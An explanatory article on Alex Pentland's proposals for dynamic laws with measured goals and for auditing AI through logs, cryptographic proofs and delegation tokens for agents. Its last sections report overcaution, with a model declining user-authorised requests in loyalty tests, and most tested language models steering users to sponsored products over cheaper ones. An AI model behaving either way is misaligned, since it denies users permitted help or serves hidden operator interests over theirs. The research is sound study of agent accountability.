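# Alex Pentland's proposals for computational law and auditable AI

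## Who Pentland is and what computational law means

Alex "Sandy" Pentland is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford University who studies human behaviour through the data people leave behind. In the past decade he has turned to law. He wants legislators to state each law's purpose, measure whether the law achieves it, and adjust the law when it does not. He also wants societies to govern artificial intelligence (AI) by keeping records of what each system takes in and what it does. Both ideas belong to computational law, a field in which lawyers and computer scientists use computers to express, apply or analyse law. The field goes back at least to the 1970s, and much of the work in it has aims rather different from his.

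### From behavioural data to law

Pentland made his career at MIT, where his Human Dynamics Lab worked on what he calls social physics, which tries to describe mathematically how ideas and habits spread between people. According to *Digital Economy Lab Fellow Alex "Sandy" Pentland* (2024), a profile by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the group developed a digital health system for rural health workers that now guides services for 400 million people, and one of its spinoffs wrote identity software that most smartphones now contain. These are an employer's claims about a new colleague, but they suggest that he is used to thinking on a large scale.

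Pentland came to law by asking who should control personal data, which work of this sort depends on. He argued that people should own the data about themselves, a proposal he called the "New Deal on Data". In 2008 he began co-leading discussions on the subject at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Stanford HAI describes those talks as the widely recognised origin of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. That description is generous, since the regulation replaced a 1995 directive that already held many of its principles. MIT IDE makes the more modest claim, in *How to Create a Social Contract for the Digital World* (2019), that he co-led discussions that led to the regulation.

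In a seminar at MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE), Pentland held up Estonia as a model. Estonian law spells out who may use personal data, continuous audits track the use, and citizens can find out who has asked for their records. He also described Open Algorithms, a project in which researchers bring a vetted algorithm to a body of data instead of taking the data away. His later advice on AI is similar, in that he recommends keeping a record of its use and letting others check it. At the seminar he also compared laws to algorithms because both codify a decision, which for a law is the decision about what is legal.

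In spring 2024 Pentland joined Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, where he leads research on digital platforms and society. He told Stanford HAI that he was worried about the spread of AI through medicine, transport and schools, not about artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with human-like ability across all kinds of tasks. He sees AI as a way of finding and using patterns in data, so he thinks controlling AI requires controlling the data. This extends his long-held view of privacy to AI, and it helps explain why he concentrates on a model's records and pays little attention to its inner workings.

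### What the term covers

Discussions of computational law usually start from a definition by Michael Genesereth, a computer scientist at Stanford. In *What is Computational Law?* (2021), written for Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics (CodeX), he defines it as "the branch of legal informatics concerned with the automation of legal reasoning". Legal informatics covers any use of information technology in law. To count as computational law under Genesereth's definition, a program must apply rules to a real or hypothetical case without further help from a legal expert. The legal database Westlaw does not qualify, because a lawyer still has to interpret the search results.

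Others define the field more broadly. Chau and Livermore (2024), in *Computational Legal Studies Comes of Age*, divide the research into law-as-code, which turns rules into instructions a computer can execute, and law-as-data, which looks for patterns in large collections of legal texts. Robert Mahari, Pentland's doctoral student and most frequent co-author on law, goes further in *Toward the computational transformation of legal theory and practice* (2025), grouping the empirical study of legal systems, software for lawyers and new kinds of regulation under one name. Pentland's work on law fits this broad definition but fits Genesereth's poorly, because most of it is not about automating legal reasoning.

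Genesereth himself focuses on compliance software, which checks whether people follow rules, helps them do so, or makes them do so. The rules need not be statutes. He mentions building codes, export restrictions and workplace safety law, but also insurance contracts, company travel policies and the rules of games. His standard example is TurboTax, which millions of people use to prepare their American tax returns. The user types in figures, and the program computes the tax due and fills in the forms.

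Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explains why tax is unusually well suited to computation. The inputs and outputs are mostly numbers, and the legal reasoning between them is mostly arithmetic, such as applying a rate table to the income on a wage statement. The facts already exist in digital form, and each piece of evidence can be traced to a source document. Unlawful results still occur, but Wiles attributes most of them to people who manipulate how real-world facts are translated into accounting categories, and few to the calculation itself. For example, if a carpenter buys a van and claims that four-fifths of its mileage is for work, the program will calculate the deduction correctly from that figure but cannot tell whether the figure is true.

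Few branches of law suit computation this well, which is one reason computational law is still a specialist field after some fifty years. Wiles adds a commercial reason: progress speeds up when a new burden on business makes automation worth paying for, as financial regulation did after the 2008 crisis and the GDPR did in Europe. One product of the European funding is the DAPRECO knowledge base, which states provisions of the GDPR in formal logic. Pentland had helped bring about the GDPR through earlier discussions, and it brought money into computational law shortly before he entered the field.

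TurboTax encodes one company's reading of the tax code. Under *rules as code*, the public body that makes a rule would itself publish it in executable form, alongside the ordinary text or instead of it. Researchers tried the technique long before governments took an interest. In a 1986 project that Chau and Livermore recount, a team modelled part of the British Nationality Act as nested if-then statements, so that a computer could take in facts such as a person's length of stay and visa status and return an answer on citizenship. The Act also requires "good character", which no single if-then statement captures because officials can disagree about what it means and court decisions can change its meaning over time. More recent projects have produced tools for writing rules as code, including Catala, a programming language for statutes.

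Predicting what courts will do is a different task, and it doesn't require stating the rules. A researcher gathers past cases, records features of each, and looks for those that correlate with the result. One study among CodeX's *Projects* covers 112,312 civil lawsuits in the US District Courts. Its researchers found that judges' biographies and early-career citation records predict decisions with an accuracy of at least 65%, and that extraneous factors significantly influence rulings for 6–8% of judges. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because always guessing the more common of two outcomes is also right more than half the time, though a litigant might still pay for the extra accuracy.

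Pentland wants to know whether the law works, whereas compliance programs, official code and court forecasts all start from the law as it stands. Suppose a legislature passes a tax relief to help people buy a first home. Software can compute the relief, the tax authority can publish it as code, and a statistical model can predict how a judge will rule on a disputed claim, but the legislature may still not know whether more people bought homes. Pentland thinks it should find out. He describes a law as a *legal algorithm*, a procedure that takes facts from society and produces decisions meant to have social effects. Officials can run a legal algorithm with paper forms and no computer.

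### law.MIT.edu and the Computational Law Report

MIT has no law school, but it does have law.MIT.edu, a research and teaching programme that grew up around Pentland's lab. *law.MIT.edu Research and Development*, a draft statement of aims from about 2016, commits the programme to building legal foundations for the ownership of personal data and applying social physics to law. It also identifies a growing problem with algorithmic systems that automate decisions about important resources, and proposes to address it through transparency, accountability and a continuing role for humans. The interest in holding automated systems accountable therefore predates the current wave of AI.

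Daniel "Dazza" Greenwood is the programme's executive director. According to Stanford Law School's short biography, *Dazza Greenwood*, he is also a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, a consultant on legal technology, and the lead on the Data Rights Protocol, a technical standard through which consumers can exercise their data rights with companies. His draft list of the programme's projects, *law.MIT.edu/research*, includes work he leads on how lawyers should phrase requests to generative AI. It also includes Mahari's AutoLAW, a model trained on 530,000 legal arguments from US federal opinions, which predicts which passage from an earlier decision bears on a new argument. In 96% of unseen test examples, the right passage was among its first ten suggestions. The list names Pentland as a collaborator on competition law and on the design of adaptable laws.

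Greenwood and Bryan Wilson, a fellow at MIT Connection Science, taught a free course in January 2020, MIT's *Computational Law IAP Workshop 2020*. It opened with a session on tax as a computational legal system, and Pentland lectured on legal algorithms the next day. For a final project, students could write about something they had learned or build an app that computed some piece of law.

The same circle produced the Computational Law Report. Tashea's ABA Journal article, *Reinventing the staid field of legal academic writing*, reported that MIT announced the Report in April 2019 and released the first issue on 6 December. Wilson was editor-in-chief and Greenwood executive producer. Wilson saw MIT's lack of a law school as a freedom, since nobody there had a tradition of legal publishing to defend. The editors promised peer review, which American law journals have mostly done without, and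 planned to publish software and datasets alongside articles for other researchers to build on. In *Release Notes 3.2*, Wilson (2021) recalled that the publication had started with no team and no pipeline of articles, and had accepted submissions that were only ideas.

The Media Lab, which helped start the Report, came under scrutiny a few months after the announcement for undisclosed financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Wilson told Tashea that the Report was based at Connection Science, a separate centre, and that the Report's only donation had come, without conditions, from Thomson Reuters. That company owns Westlaw and so has a commercial interest in legal technology. Connection Science publishes a list of its donors, but Thomson Reuters was not on it when Tashea looked.

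Pentland acted more as a patron than an editor. He directed Connection Science. The MIT Media Lab introduced him as "our faculty sponsor" in its notice of his essay *A Perspective on Legal Algorithms*. Megan Ma, who heads a Stanford legal innovation lab, has served as managing editor, according to the National Law Review's *Megan Ma*.

The Report's ties to Stanford grew gradually. In August 2022 it published a special release, MIT Computational Law Report's *CodeX* (2022), on computer-interpretable insurance contracts, a project of Genesereth's centre. Mahari later served as associate director of CodeX, Greenwood became an affiliate, and Pentland moved to Stanford in 2024. By November 2025 Stanford Law School's website held copies of articles from the MIT years. The publication there is called Stanford Computational Law Report, takes new submissions, and lists its editors as affiliated with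 both universities. The Report probably came to Stanford because of the shared staff. Its content is free to reuse under a Creative Commons licence and ranges from peer-reviewed articles to podcasts, games and working code.

Contributors to the Report disagree about how much of law a computer can or should handle, so an article in it is not evidence of what Pentland thinks. The December 2021 release included *The Legacy of Hammurabi* (Genesereth, 2021), on the promise of automated compliance. It also included an essay by Laurence Diver on what happens to the force of legal language when the language is code, and a piece by Keith Porcaro on the practical effects of software that assesses defendants before trial. In September 2022, Frank Fagan contributed an article on the limits of machine learning in law.

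### Pentland's main statements

Pentland has made two proposals in talks, essays and a book, some of them with co-authors. The first is for laws with goals that are measured. The second is for AI with audit trails, which are lasting records of a system's inputs, decisions and actions that others can examine.

- 2017: a talk for the online magazine Edge, on judging AI by the data it receives and the decisions it makes.
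- 2019: "A Perspective on Legal Algorithms", on law as itself a kind of algorithm.
- 2022: Pentland and Mahari (2022), in *Legal Dynamism*, on laws that legislators measure and revise as conditions change.
- 2023: "Transparency by Design for Large Language Models", with Mahari and Tobin South, on AI systems that give useful answers without their reasoning.
- 2025: *Shared Wisdom*, a book that takes up the oversight of AI for general readers.
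- 2026: the keynote on 16 April at FutureLaw, a conference that CodeX devoted that year to AI agents, systems that act on someone's behalf.

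## Laws with stated goals, metrics and adjustable rules

Pentland presented law as a kind of algorithm in his 2019 essay "A Perspective on Legal Algorithms". According to the MIT Media Lab's summary, he also told lawyers that their profession could create new business instead of being a cost and a source of friction. *Building the New Economy* (Pentland, Lipton and Hardjono, 2021) covers the wider question of who controls data and AI, and ends with a chapter by Pentland on legal algorithms.

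"Legal Dynamism", which Pentland and Mahari published in September 2022, proposes dynamic laws that contain their own goals, metrics for judging success, and a way of changing the rule when the results are poor. They reason that a legal algorithm resembles other systems in which people and machines work together. Engineers repeatedly measure how such systems perform and redesign them, and they want legislators to do the same with laws.

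Pentland and Mahari cite a precedent in Thomas Jefferson, who argued to James Madison in 1789 that every law should expire after nineteen years because no generation may bind the next. They add the practical reason that laws go out of date. Jefferson might have objected to their remedy, because a dynamic law could change for decades without a vote as long as it stayed within bounds set by an earlier legislature, whereas under his proposal the legislature would have to vote again when a law expired.

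### A speed limit that can move

The simplest example in the article is a speed limit. Under an ordinary law, drivers may go up to 80 kilometres per hour on a certain road. A dynamic version would have three parts:

- Objective: as few road accidents as possible on this highway.
- Metrics: the number of accidents per day, and the average journey time.
- Permitted range: speed limits between 70 and 100 km/h.

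The road authority could then set a higher limit on straight stretches or when traffic is light, set a lower one on bends, and revise both as accident records came in. If 60 km/h looked safer still from the records, the authority would have to go back to the legislature to impose it, because 60 lies outside the range. Pentland and Mahari admit that constantly changing limits would confuse drivers, but they think the idea will seem less far-fetched if computers one day do the driving. Many motorways already have electronic signs that lower the limit in heavy traffic. A dynamic law would also state the purpose of the limit and the test of whether it works.

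A dynamic speed limit needs no code, and it differs from a statute transcribed into code. To transcribe the statute, a programmer would write that any speed above 80 is a violation, and that figure would stay in the code until the legislature changed it, regardless of how many people died on the road. Even this rule leaves room for interpretation. In an experiment reported by Robohub, 52 programmers automated the same limit, and their programs issued different numbers of tickets.

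A lower speed limit may prevent accidents but lengthen journeys, so someone has to decide how many minutes of delay are worth one accident fewer. Pentland and Mahari leave the relative importance of goals to democratic debate. Accidents are also rare on any single road, which makes the effect of a new limit hard to measure. Suppose a highway averages 12 accidents a year and a lower limit would prevent a quarter of them. The expected number would fall to 9, but chance alone typically moves a yearly count of 12 up or down by three or four. The authority would need several years of records, or data from many similar roads, to know that the lower limit had worked, but it would see the longer journeys on the first day. An impatient authority could easily end up adjusting the limit based on journey time, although accidents matter more.

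### The five components

The first of the general design's five components is a set of performance goals. Legislators specify what the law is for, including secondary aims such as keeping compliance costs low. They have to revisit these goals once the law is in use, because it may do unforeseen harm. For example, rules against money laundering can create barriers for minority communities that rely on remittances, the money that migrants send home. Once officials notice this, they add access to the financial system as a goal.

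Each goal then needs measurement criteria, ideally ones that officials can apply cheaply and in real time. Pentland and Mahari want public agreement on these too, since a poor measure can hide harm to the people it ought to protect. For example, if banks shut out every member of a group that made up 2% of the population, officials who tracked the overall share of people with bank accounts could still record 98%.

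Pentland and Mahari propose testing laws before they are launched. They point to the randomised trials of social programmes for which Esther Duflo, Abhijit Banerjee and Michael Kremer won a Nobel Prize. They also mention the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states. Because each state modifies the drafts to suit itself, the country becomes a natural experiment. They would go further and try out proposed laws in "representative samples of consenting communities". It may be hard to find communities that are both representative and consenting. A town that volunteers for a new speed law probably cares more about road safety than its neighbours, so the law may work better there than elsewhere.

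The fourth component is a robust, adaptive design. Pentland and Mahari want complex regulation built in modules so that officials can trace a fault to one part and fix it without disturbing the rest. In a law on bank reporting, the sum that triggers a report might be one module and the identity check on new customers another. People also need law to be stable, so the legislature has to set bounds on how much each part can change, and get broad agreement on them. In the speed-limit example, the bounds are 70 and 100 km/h.

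The final part of the design is continuous auditing, in which officials keep measuring for as long as the law is in force. Data holders need a reason to share their data, and the results must reach a body with the power to change the rule. Where people try to evade the law, auditors will also have to keep changing their methods.

### Reports of suspicious transactions

Pentland and Mahari develop the design most fully for the reports that banks file about suspicious transactions. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, recommends that countries require a report whenever a bank suspects a link to crime. The US Bank Secrecy Act covers transactions over $5,000 that seem illegal or do not fit the customer's usual behaviour. A bank that reports too little risks a penalty, while the cost of handling needless reports falls largely on the regulator,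 so it is safest for the bank to report anything doubtful. Pentland and Mahari give no figures for how many needless reports banks file.

Pentland and Mahari blame the form of the law. An open-ended law leaves the details to the bank and lets the regulator punish it later for getting them wrong, so the bank concentrates on showing that it followed a process. Under a dynamic law, the main goal would be to report every transaction connected with crime. The secondary goals would be to limit needless reports and costs and to avoid bias against particular groups. The law would also have to set acceptable trade-offs with privacy and access to banking. A regulator could monitor the results and revise the reporting scheme. Pentland and Mahari would also accept a consortium of financial institutions in this role, but critics could object that banks would write the rules to suit themselves.

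Pentland and Mahari also want banks to pool data, because criminals can spread their transactions over several institutions and each one then sees only a fragment. They suggest that newer computational methods may let banks collaborate without sharing sensitive data.

Pentland and Mahari would start with cryptocurrency. Most crypto assets leave a public record of every transaction, so a regulator could try a new reporting rule on a sample of them before launching it more widely. Smart contracts, programs that run on the currency's network, could put each revision of the rule into effect automatically. Pentland and Mahari note exceptions such as Zcash, a currency that conceals transactions, and Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' funds to hide where they came from. These exceptions are a problem because money launderers would presumably choose them.

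The same thinking applies to a central bank digital currency, an electronic form of a country's official money. In *AML by design*, Mahari, Hardjono and Pentland argue that a central bank could choose technical features that make its currency inherently resistant to money laundering. The bank could then measure in real time how well those features work, and redesign them to better balance anti-money laundering (AML) with privacy, financial inclusion and the cost of compliance.

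Some central banks already have a control they could adjust this way. Kakebayashi, Presto and colleagues found in *Policy Design of Retail Central Bank Digital Currencies* (2023) that the most common control in newly launched projects is a cap on how much a person may hold or send, which varies with how thoroughly their identity has been checked. Raising the cap for users who have had only light identity checks would help people without identity papers pay their rent, but it would also help money launderers. A central bank that measured both effects could adjust the cap in small steps.

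### What a hit rate leaves out

Pentland and Mahari suggest several simple metrics for bank reporting, including the fraction of reports that lead to the discovery of crime. This hit rate could badly mislead a regulator who relied on it alone. In an invented example, Bank A and Bank B each handle 1,000 criminal transactions in a year. Bank A files 10,000 reports and catches 200 of these transactions, a hit rate of 2%. Bank B files only 100 reports and catches 80, a hit rate of 80%. Bank B's hit rate is forty times higher, but it caught only 8% of its criminal transactions, while Bank A caught 20%. A regulator who rewarded the hit rate would encourage Bank A to report only when it was almost certain of a crime.

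Counting the crimes caught, 200 at Bank A and 80 at Bank B, does not reliably correct this, because the regulator cannot see the 800 that Bank A missed or the 920 that Bank B missed. It therefore cannot know that each bank had 1,000 crimes to find. If Bank A had instead handled 10,000 criminal transactions, its 200 would be only 2% of them, compared with Bank B's 8%, and Bank B would be ahead on both measures.

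Pentland and Mahari recognise that missed crimes are hard to count. They propose using several metrics together, setting benchmark tasks that check whether a bank reports a given type of behaviour, and continually revising the whole set. When police catch a criminal organisation, its past transactions can be used to test how many the banks reported. In the invented example, suppose a gang had moved money through each bank 50 times, and Bank A had reported 10 of these transactions and Bank B 4. The regulator could then estimate that Bank A reports 20% of such transactions and Bank B 8%, figures it previously lacked.

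This is a good answer, but it has weaknesses. Gangs that get caught may be clumsier than those that don't, which would make both estimates too high. A bank that learns which patterns are in the benchmark can also tune its software to find little else.

### When regulators set the outcome

Governments have long used a related approach, performance-based regulation, in which the regulator sets an outcome and lets each firm decide how to reach it. A limit on exhaust emissions is the standard example. Dynamic laws are only partly similar, because a driver under a dynamic speed limit still has a definite number to obey. Both approaches fail if nobody can measure the outcome properly.

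The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, holds that well-crafted performance standards are often more effective and efficient than rules that prescribe a particular design. But Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, found that the case for the approach was still largely theoretical and that researchers had done little empirical work on it.

The best-documented failures concern diesel engines. In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested truck engines in a laboratory at set speeds and loads. According to Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, manufacturers programmed the engines to run cleanly under those conditions and to save fuel on the open road. The trucks emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers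 contested the EPA's claim that they had installed illegal devices, but settled in 1998 for $83 million.

Volkswagen then did much the same with its diesel cars for nearly seven years, and on the road they polluted at more than 40 times the legal limit. The EPA had a clear goal, a numerical metric and twenty years' warning, but regulators found out only because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road, as Coglianese recounts in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*.

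New Zealand's building code failed without any comparable trick. The country adopted performance-based building control in the early 1990s, and up to nearly 90,000 buildings turned out to be leaky and mouldy. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, cite a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that put the liability at NZ$11.3 billion. A house may not leak until years after its builder has been paid, so even an honest count of leaks would have reached officials only after thousands more houses had been built. In 2004 New Zealand replaced the regime with one that was more conservative but still performance-based, according to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a study of the country's building controls.

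American air bag regulation came closer to success. The first safety standard relied on crash-test dummies the size of an average man, so manufacturers designed air bags that protected average men. In minor collisions, these air bags killed children and small adults in the front seat. After learning of the deaths, regulators introduced dummies of several sizes. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (Coglianese, The Regulatory Review, 2017) describes a similar history for child-resistant packaging. Many adults also had trouble opening the first containers, so they left their aspirin bottles open. It took years for regulators to require child-resistant packaging that adults could open easily.

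In both cases officials measured, noticed the harm and revised, which is what Pentland and Mahari recommend. But the fault was in the test itself. A law that let officials adjust only the required score, within a range fixed in advance, would not have let them change the dummy. Pentland and Mahari do call for metrics to change over time, and judging by the air bags, changing them will often matter more than adjusting the rule.

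Regular adjustment may also do little to stop firms from gaming a rule. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, Xufeng He (2026) simulated markets of 80 firms that learn by trial and error which of seven strategies pays best, from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. Each firm's conduct has a risk score, and the legal limit starts at 0.58. A firm counts as hugging the limit if its score is at most 0.045 below it.

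| Type of rule | Firms just inside the limit | Consumer harm (model's index) |
|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Machine-readable and fixed | 41.1% | 0.202 |
| Machine-readable, with regular updates | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| Machine-readable, with updates, randomised audits and outcome checks | 38.0% | 0.177 |

In the simulation, making the rule machine-readable led more firms to move to the edge of what it allowed, and consumers suffered more harm. Regular updates reduced the harm slightly but did not reliably reduce the number of firms at the edge, because many simply found the new one. The version with randomised audits and checks on actual harm did better for the same expected number of audits. Most of the improvement came from the outcome checks. In a smaller set of runs, removing them raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the randomisation raised it only to 0.179.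 This supports Pentland and Mahari's insistence on measuring outcomes more than their hopes for frequent adjustment. However, the most elaborate design still ended up with about as much harm as the vague rule that was never updated. The firms' costs and payoffs are assumptions rather than data from a real industry, so the simulation can show that such gaming is possible but not how common it would be.

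The risk these problems pose to a dynamic law depends on who supplies the data. Drivers can't easily falsify the number of accidents on a highway, so the speed limit is an example that favors the proposal. Banks, by contrast, hold most of the records a regulator would need to judge their reporting, and they would know which measures the regulator was using.

### From proposal to practice

Pentland and Mahari suggest cryptocurrency as a place to pilot a dynamic law but describe no trial of one. Greenwood's project list, *law.MIT.edu/research*, presents legal dynamism as an idea explored in an article and mentions no pilot. Adaptive governance was one of the themes of Mahari's doctoral thesis. His committee included Gabriele Mazzini, who had led the European Commission's team on the AI Act, according to MIT Media Lab's *Robert Mahari Dissertation Defense*.

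Other legal scholars have proposed similar ideas. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany wants legislatures to pass laws now that take effect only if certain things happen. If AI destroyed jobs, for instance, unemployment benefits would rise automatically. The legislature would decide every response in advance, so companies could read the rules before they applied. Pentland and Mahari would have the legislature fix only the goals and the range, which leaves more room to learn from experience but makes the law harder to predict. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) rejects this whole approach, arguing that the law must not try to keep up with technology, however fast it moves, partly because regulated industries may capture the regulators.

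In *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (2025), Cohen, Edwards and colleagues come closest to a plan for government. They cite a US government study of 16 federal rules that took about four years on average, and in one case nearly fourteen. A metric that updates daily is of little use to an agency this slow. They propose new statutory powers for faster, repeated rulemaking, along with "policy sandboxes", experimental regimes with closer oversight and settings that a regulator can adjust. But they limit the proposal to economic and social regulation and make no recommendations for law enforcement, where they think very different due process considerations apply. This excludes speeding fines. Reports of suspicious transactions, which banks file so that the authorities can catch criminals, are a borderline case.

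## Auditing AI by what it takes in and what it does

Pentland proposed judging AI by its results five years before he and Mahari proposed judging laws that way. In his Edge talk *The Human Strategy*, Pentland (2017) argued that people can govern an AI system without understanding how it works. They need only "watch what it eats and what it does", meaning the data it receives and the decisions it makes. This input-output auditing lets anyone who can see both ask whether a decision discriminates, however complicated the system is.

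Pentland applied the same test to government. He said courts and agencies resemble AI in that they take in rules, elaborate them and make decisions that affect people's lives. Nobody can know whether a court is fair without a record of the cases brought before it and what it decided. He recalled a meeting in Oxford where one speaker described the horrible things AI might do. A justice minister from an East African country replied that almost anything would be an improvement on the current system.

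The minister had a point, since an algorithm should be compared with the official it would replace. But a judge gives reasons that the losing side can challenge on appeal, and a log of inputs and decisions may not include any. Pentland was willing to do without reasons as long as he knew what the system had decided and on what evidence.

The talk was based on Open Algorithms, the project that sends vetted algorithms to the data. Companies and governments contribute data, interested parties check where it came from and whether the questions are fair, and the organisers publish the answers, much as a census bureau does. For AI, Pentland proposed a sandbox, a closed environment where observers can see everything that enters and leaves. His group had tried the approach on questions such as where poverty was concentrated in Africa and which London communities were under stress. Those projects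 produced statistics about populations, so they are weak evidence that the method works on a system that makes decisions about individuals. A system may also behave differently outside the sandbox, as Volkswagen's engines did outside the laboratory. Records of real use avoid that problem, and Pentland's later advice is mostly about them.

### From audit logs to liability

At an MIT event in April 2023, Pentland warned businesses that AI regulation was coming and advised them to keep good audit logs, according to MIT IDE's *Alex Pentland Talks About the Realities of the AI Age* (2023). A month later, *Transparency by Design for Large Language Models*, which he wrote with Mahari and South, described what such a log could contain for a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

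In this proposal, auditability means being able to identify which records a system used to produce a particular output. Developers keep no account of which training texts shaped an LLM's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The design therefore supplies the important facts with each request. A law firm, for example, pools its documents in an encrypted database. When a lawyer asks for a draft, the software finds a similar document, adds the client's details and sends everything to the model. The list of what the software retrieved is the audit trail.

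Mahari and South admit that this list shows what the model had access to but not how it turned that material into an answer. Users also cannot audit the influence of the training data. Mahari and South consider errors in that data generally harmless unless they are systematic enough to cause bias. But systematic bias is one of the main things an auditor wants to find when the output is a decision about a person.

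By November 2025 Pentland had also proposed that whoever sells an AI service should pay for the harm it causes. In Stanford HAI's *Sandy Pentland* (2025), an interview about his book *Shared Wisdom*, he called for public audit trails for AI, like those for money, and said they should make compensation easy to collect. He prefers this to laws that define appropriate uses of AI from the top down.

Pentland argues that societies made electricity safer this way. Few laws concern electricity as such, but people gradually learned to make wires that don't kill, and a builder who installs the wrong ones now gets sued. With cars, people found out what caused harm and then introduced speed limits, seat belts and airbags. Both examples support learning from accidents, but neither shows that a society can do without detailed rules. A court can tell the wrong wires from the right ones largely because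 wiring codes specify them. In Pentland's examples, liability comes early and rules follow, so people are hurt before the rules arrive.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's software refuses Ana a loan. A useful log would hold the data the software received, the source of each item, the version of the model, her score, the minimum score for approval, the decision, and any change an employee made to it.

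Ana scored 610 and needed 640 to get the loan. In the log she finds a missed payment that belongs to another woman with the same name. The bank removes it and runs the same version of the model again, and the score rises to 655. Ana has now shown, without learning how the model works, that she lost the loan because of the error. If she borrowed elsewhere and paid $900 more in interest, she can claim the $900. Mahari and South had this sort of use in mind, since a person who knows which records were used in a decision has fewer places to look for a mistake.

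Bias rarely shows in one file, but an auditor with the whole log might find that the bank approved 600 of 1,000 applicants from one ethnic group and 420 of 1,000 from another, a rate 70% as high. Whether this counts as a violation depends on the threshold. American employment regulators treat a ratio below 80% as a sign of possible discrimination, while *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) uses 60% in an example about face recognition. The auditor would next compare applicants with similar incomes and repayment histories. If the bank approved 85% of such applicants in one group and 70% in the other, income and repayment history could not explain the whole gap.

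An auditor without the log can send the bank pairs of invented applications that differ only in ethnicity. If a rule forbids different treatment, a single pair with different results can establish a violation. Finding no violation proves less, as Le Merrer and colleagues point out, because no auditor can try every possible input. After 1,000 random pairs with no violation, the auditor could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 pairs in 1,000 would show one.

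Even a complete log cannot show whether the people the bank refused would have repaid, because the bank sees defaults only among borrowers it accepted. Similarly, a regulator who relies on suspicious-transaction reports cannot see the crimes that banks miss.

### Checking a secret model

Ana has to trust that the bank reran the same model that had refused her. A dishonest bank could also publish an excellent fairness result for one model and use another. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024), which Mahari and Pentland co-authored, addressed this problem with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it.

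Here the secret is the model's weights. The developer converts the model into a fixed sequence of calculations and runs it on a public test. For each test item, the software produces a proof that these calculations, using the secret weights, turned the input into the output. The proof includes a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights do. Anyone can check the proofs and work out the model's score. Later, a customer can challenge the company to prove that a particular decision came from a model with the same fingerprint.

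A company need not prove every decision, because random challenges make cheating risky. If a bank secretly used another model for 5% of its decisions, 50 random challenges would catch it about 92% of the time. The cost of each proof depends heavily on the size of the model, as South and colleagues found:

| Model | Parameters | Time to make one proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
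| Random forest | 80 | 2.9 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds |

A traditional credit-scoring model has perhaps a few dozen variables, so this method would be practical for Ana's bank. The language model was tiny by commercial standards, yet proving each token, a word or piece of a word, took 46 minutes. At that rate, proving a 100-token answer one token at a time would have taken more than three days, although computers can work on the proofs in parallel. In 2024 the method was impractical for the largest models. It also proves only that the developer ran the test, so it can't correct a fairness test that overlooks some group.

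### Agents that act for a customer

An AI agent leaves a longer trail than a credit model, because it may use a dozen websites in an afternoon. Each site's operator needs to know whom the agent represents and what it is allowed to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), which Greenwood, Mahari and Pentland co-wrote, proposes to provide this information by extending the protocols that already let people log in to one website with an account from another.

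The user logs in with an identity provider, such as Google, and registers the agent there. The user then signs a delegation token, a digital permission slip that identifies both the user and the agent and can state what the agent may do and when the permission expires. An airline could check the token, refuse to sell the agent a $900 ticket if the user's limit was $600, and log any sale it did make. Under the American law of agency, a person may have to honour a deal made by an agent who reasonably appeared to have authority. A token would let the airline check the agent's authority rather than infer it from appearances.

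Users would write their limits in plain language, an LLM would translate them into precise rules, and the users would approve the result. South and colleagues concede that people may miss translation errors, and that people stop reading approval requests when they see too many. Industry has since produced protocols with similar aims. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes one of them, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which ties the user's signed authorisation to the contents of the transaction.

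A token can show that the agent had permission to buy the ticket, but not that it looked for the best one. Loyal Agents, a joint project of Consumer Reports and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, addresses that problem. It grew out of an April 2025 workshop at Stanford Law School, described in Consumer Reports' *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents*. Pentland, the principal investigator, wants the law to bind such agents to their users' interests as it binds doctors and lawyers, according to the Secure Talk Podcast. The project also promises a neutral service to rate agents on performance and loyalty, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*.

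*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a report for the project, proposes creating these duties by contract. Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found no duty of loyalty in any of them. He then gave GPT-4o-mini, a small and by then dated OpenAI model, a contract that spelled out its duties, and tested it on 47 scenarios. An LLM judge passed it on 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all 7 business ones. In some of the failures, the model was too cautious and declined requests that its user had authorised. It passed all three scenarios that tested whether a seller's payment would sway it, but three is far too few to establish loyalty.

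*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, a 2026 preprint by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, including Pentland, cites a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. The operator's hidden instructions can cause this, so an agent's log has to include those instructions as well as the user's request. Cheong and colleagues want the log to record every case in which a provider's rules or incentives override the user's goals. Ideally, it would also list the options the agent rejected, because a customer may never see them, as Genasci Smith, Wu and King observe in *Designing Loyalty* (2026).

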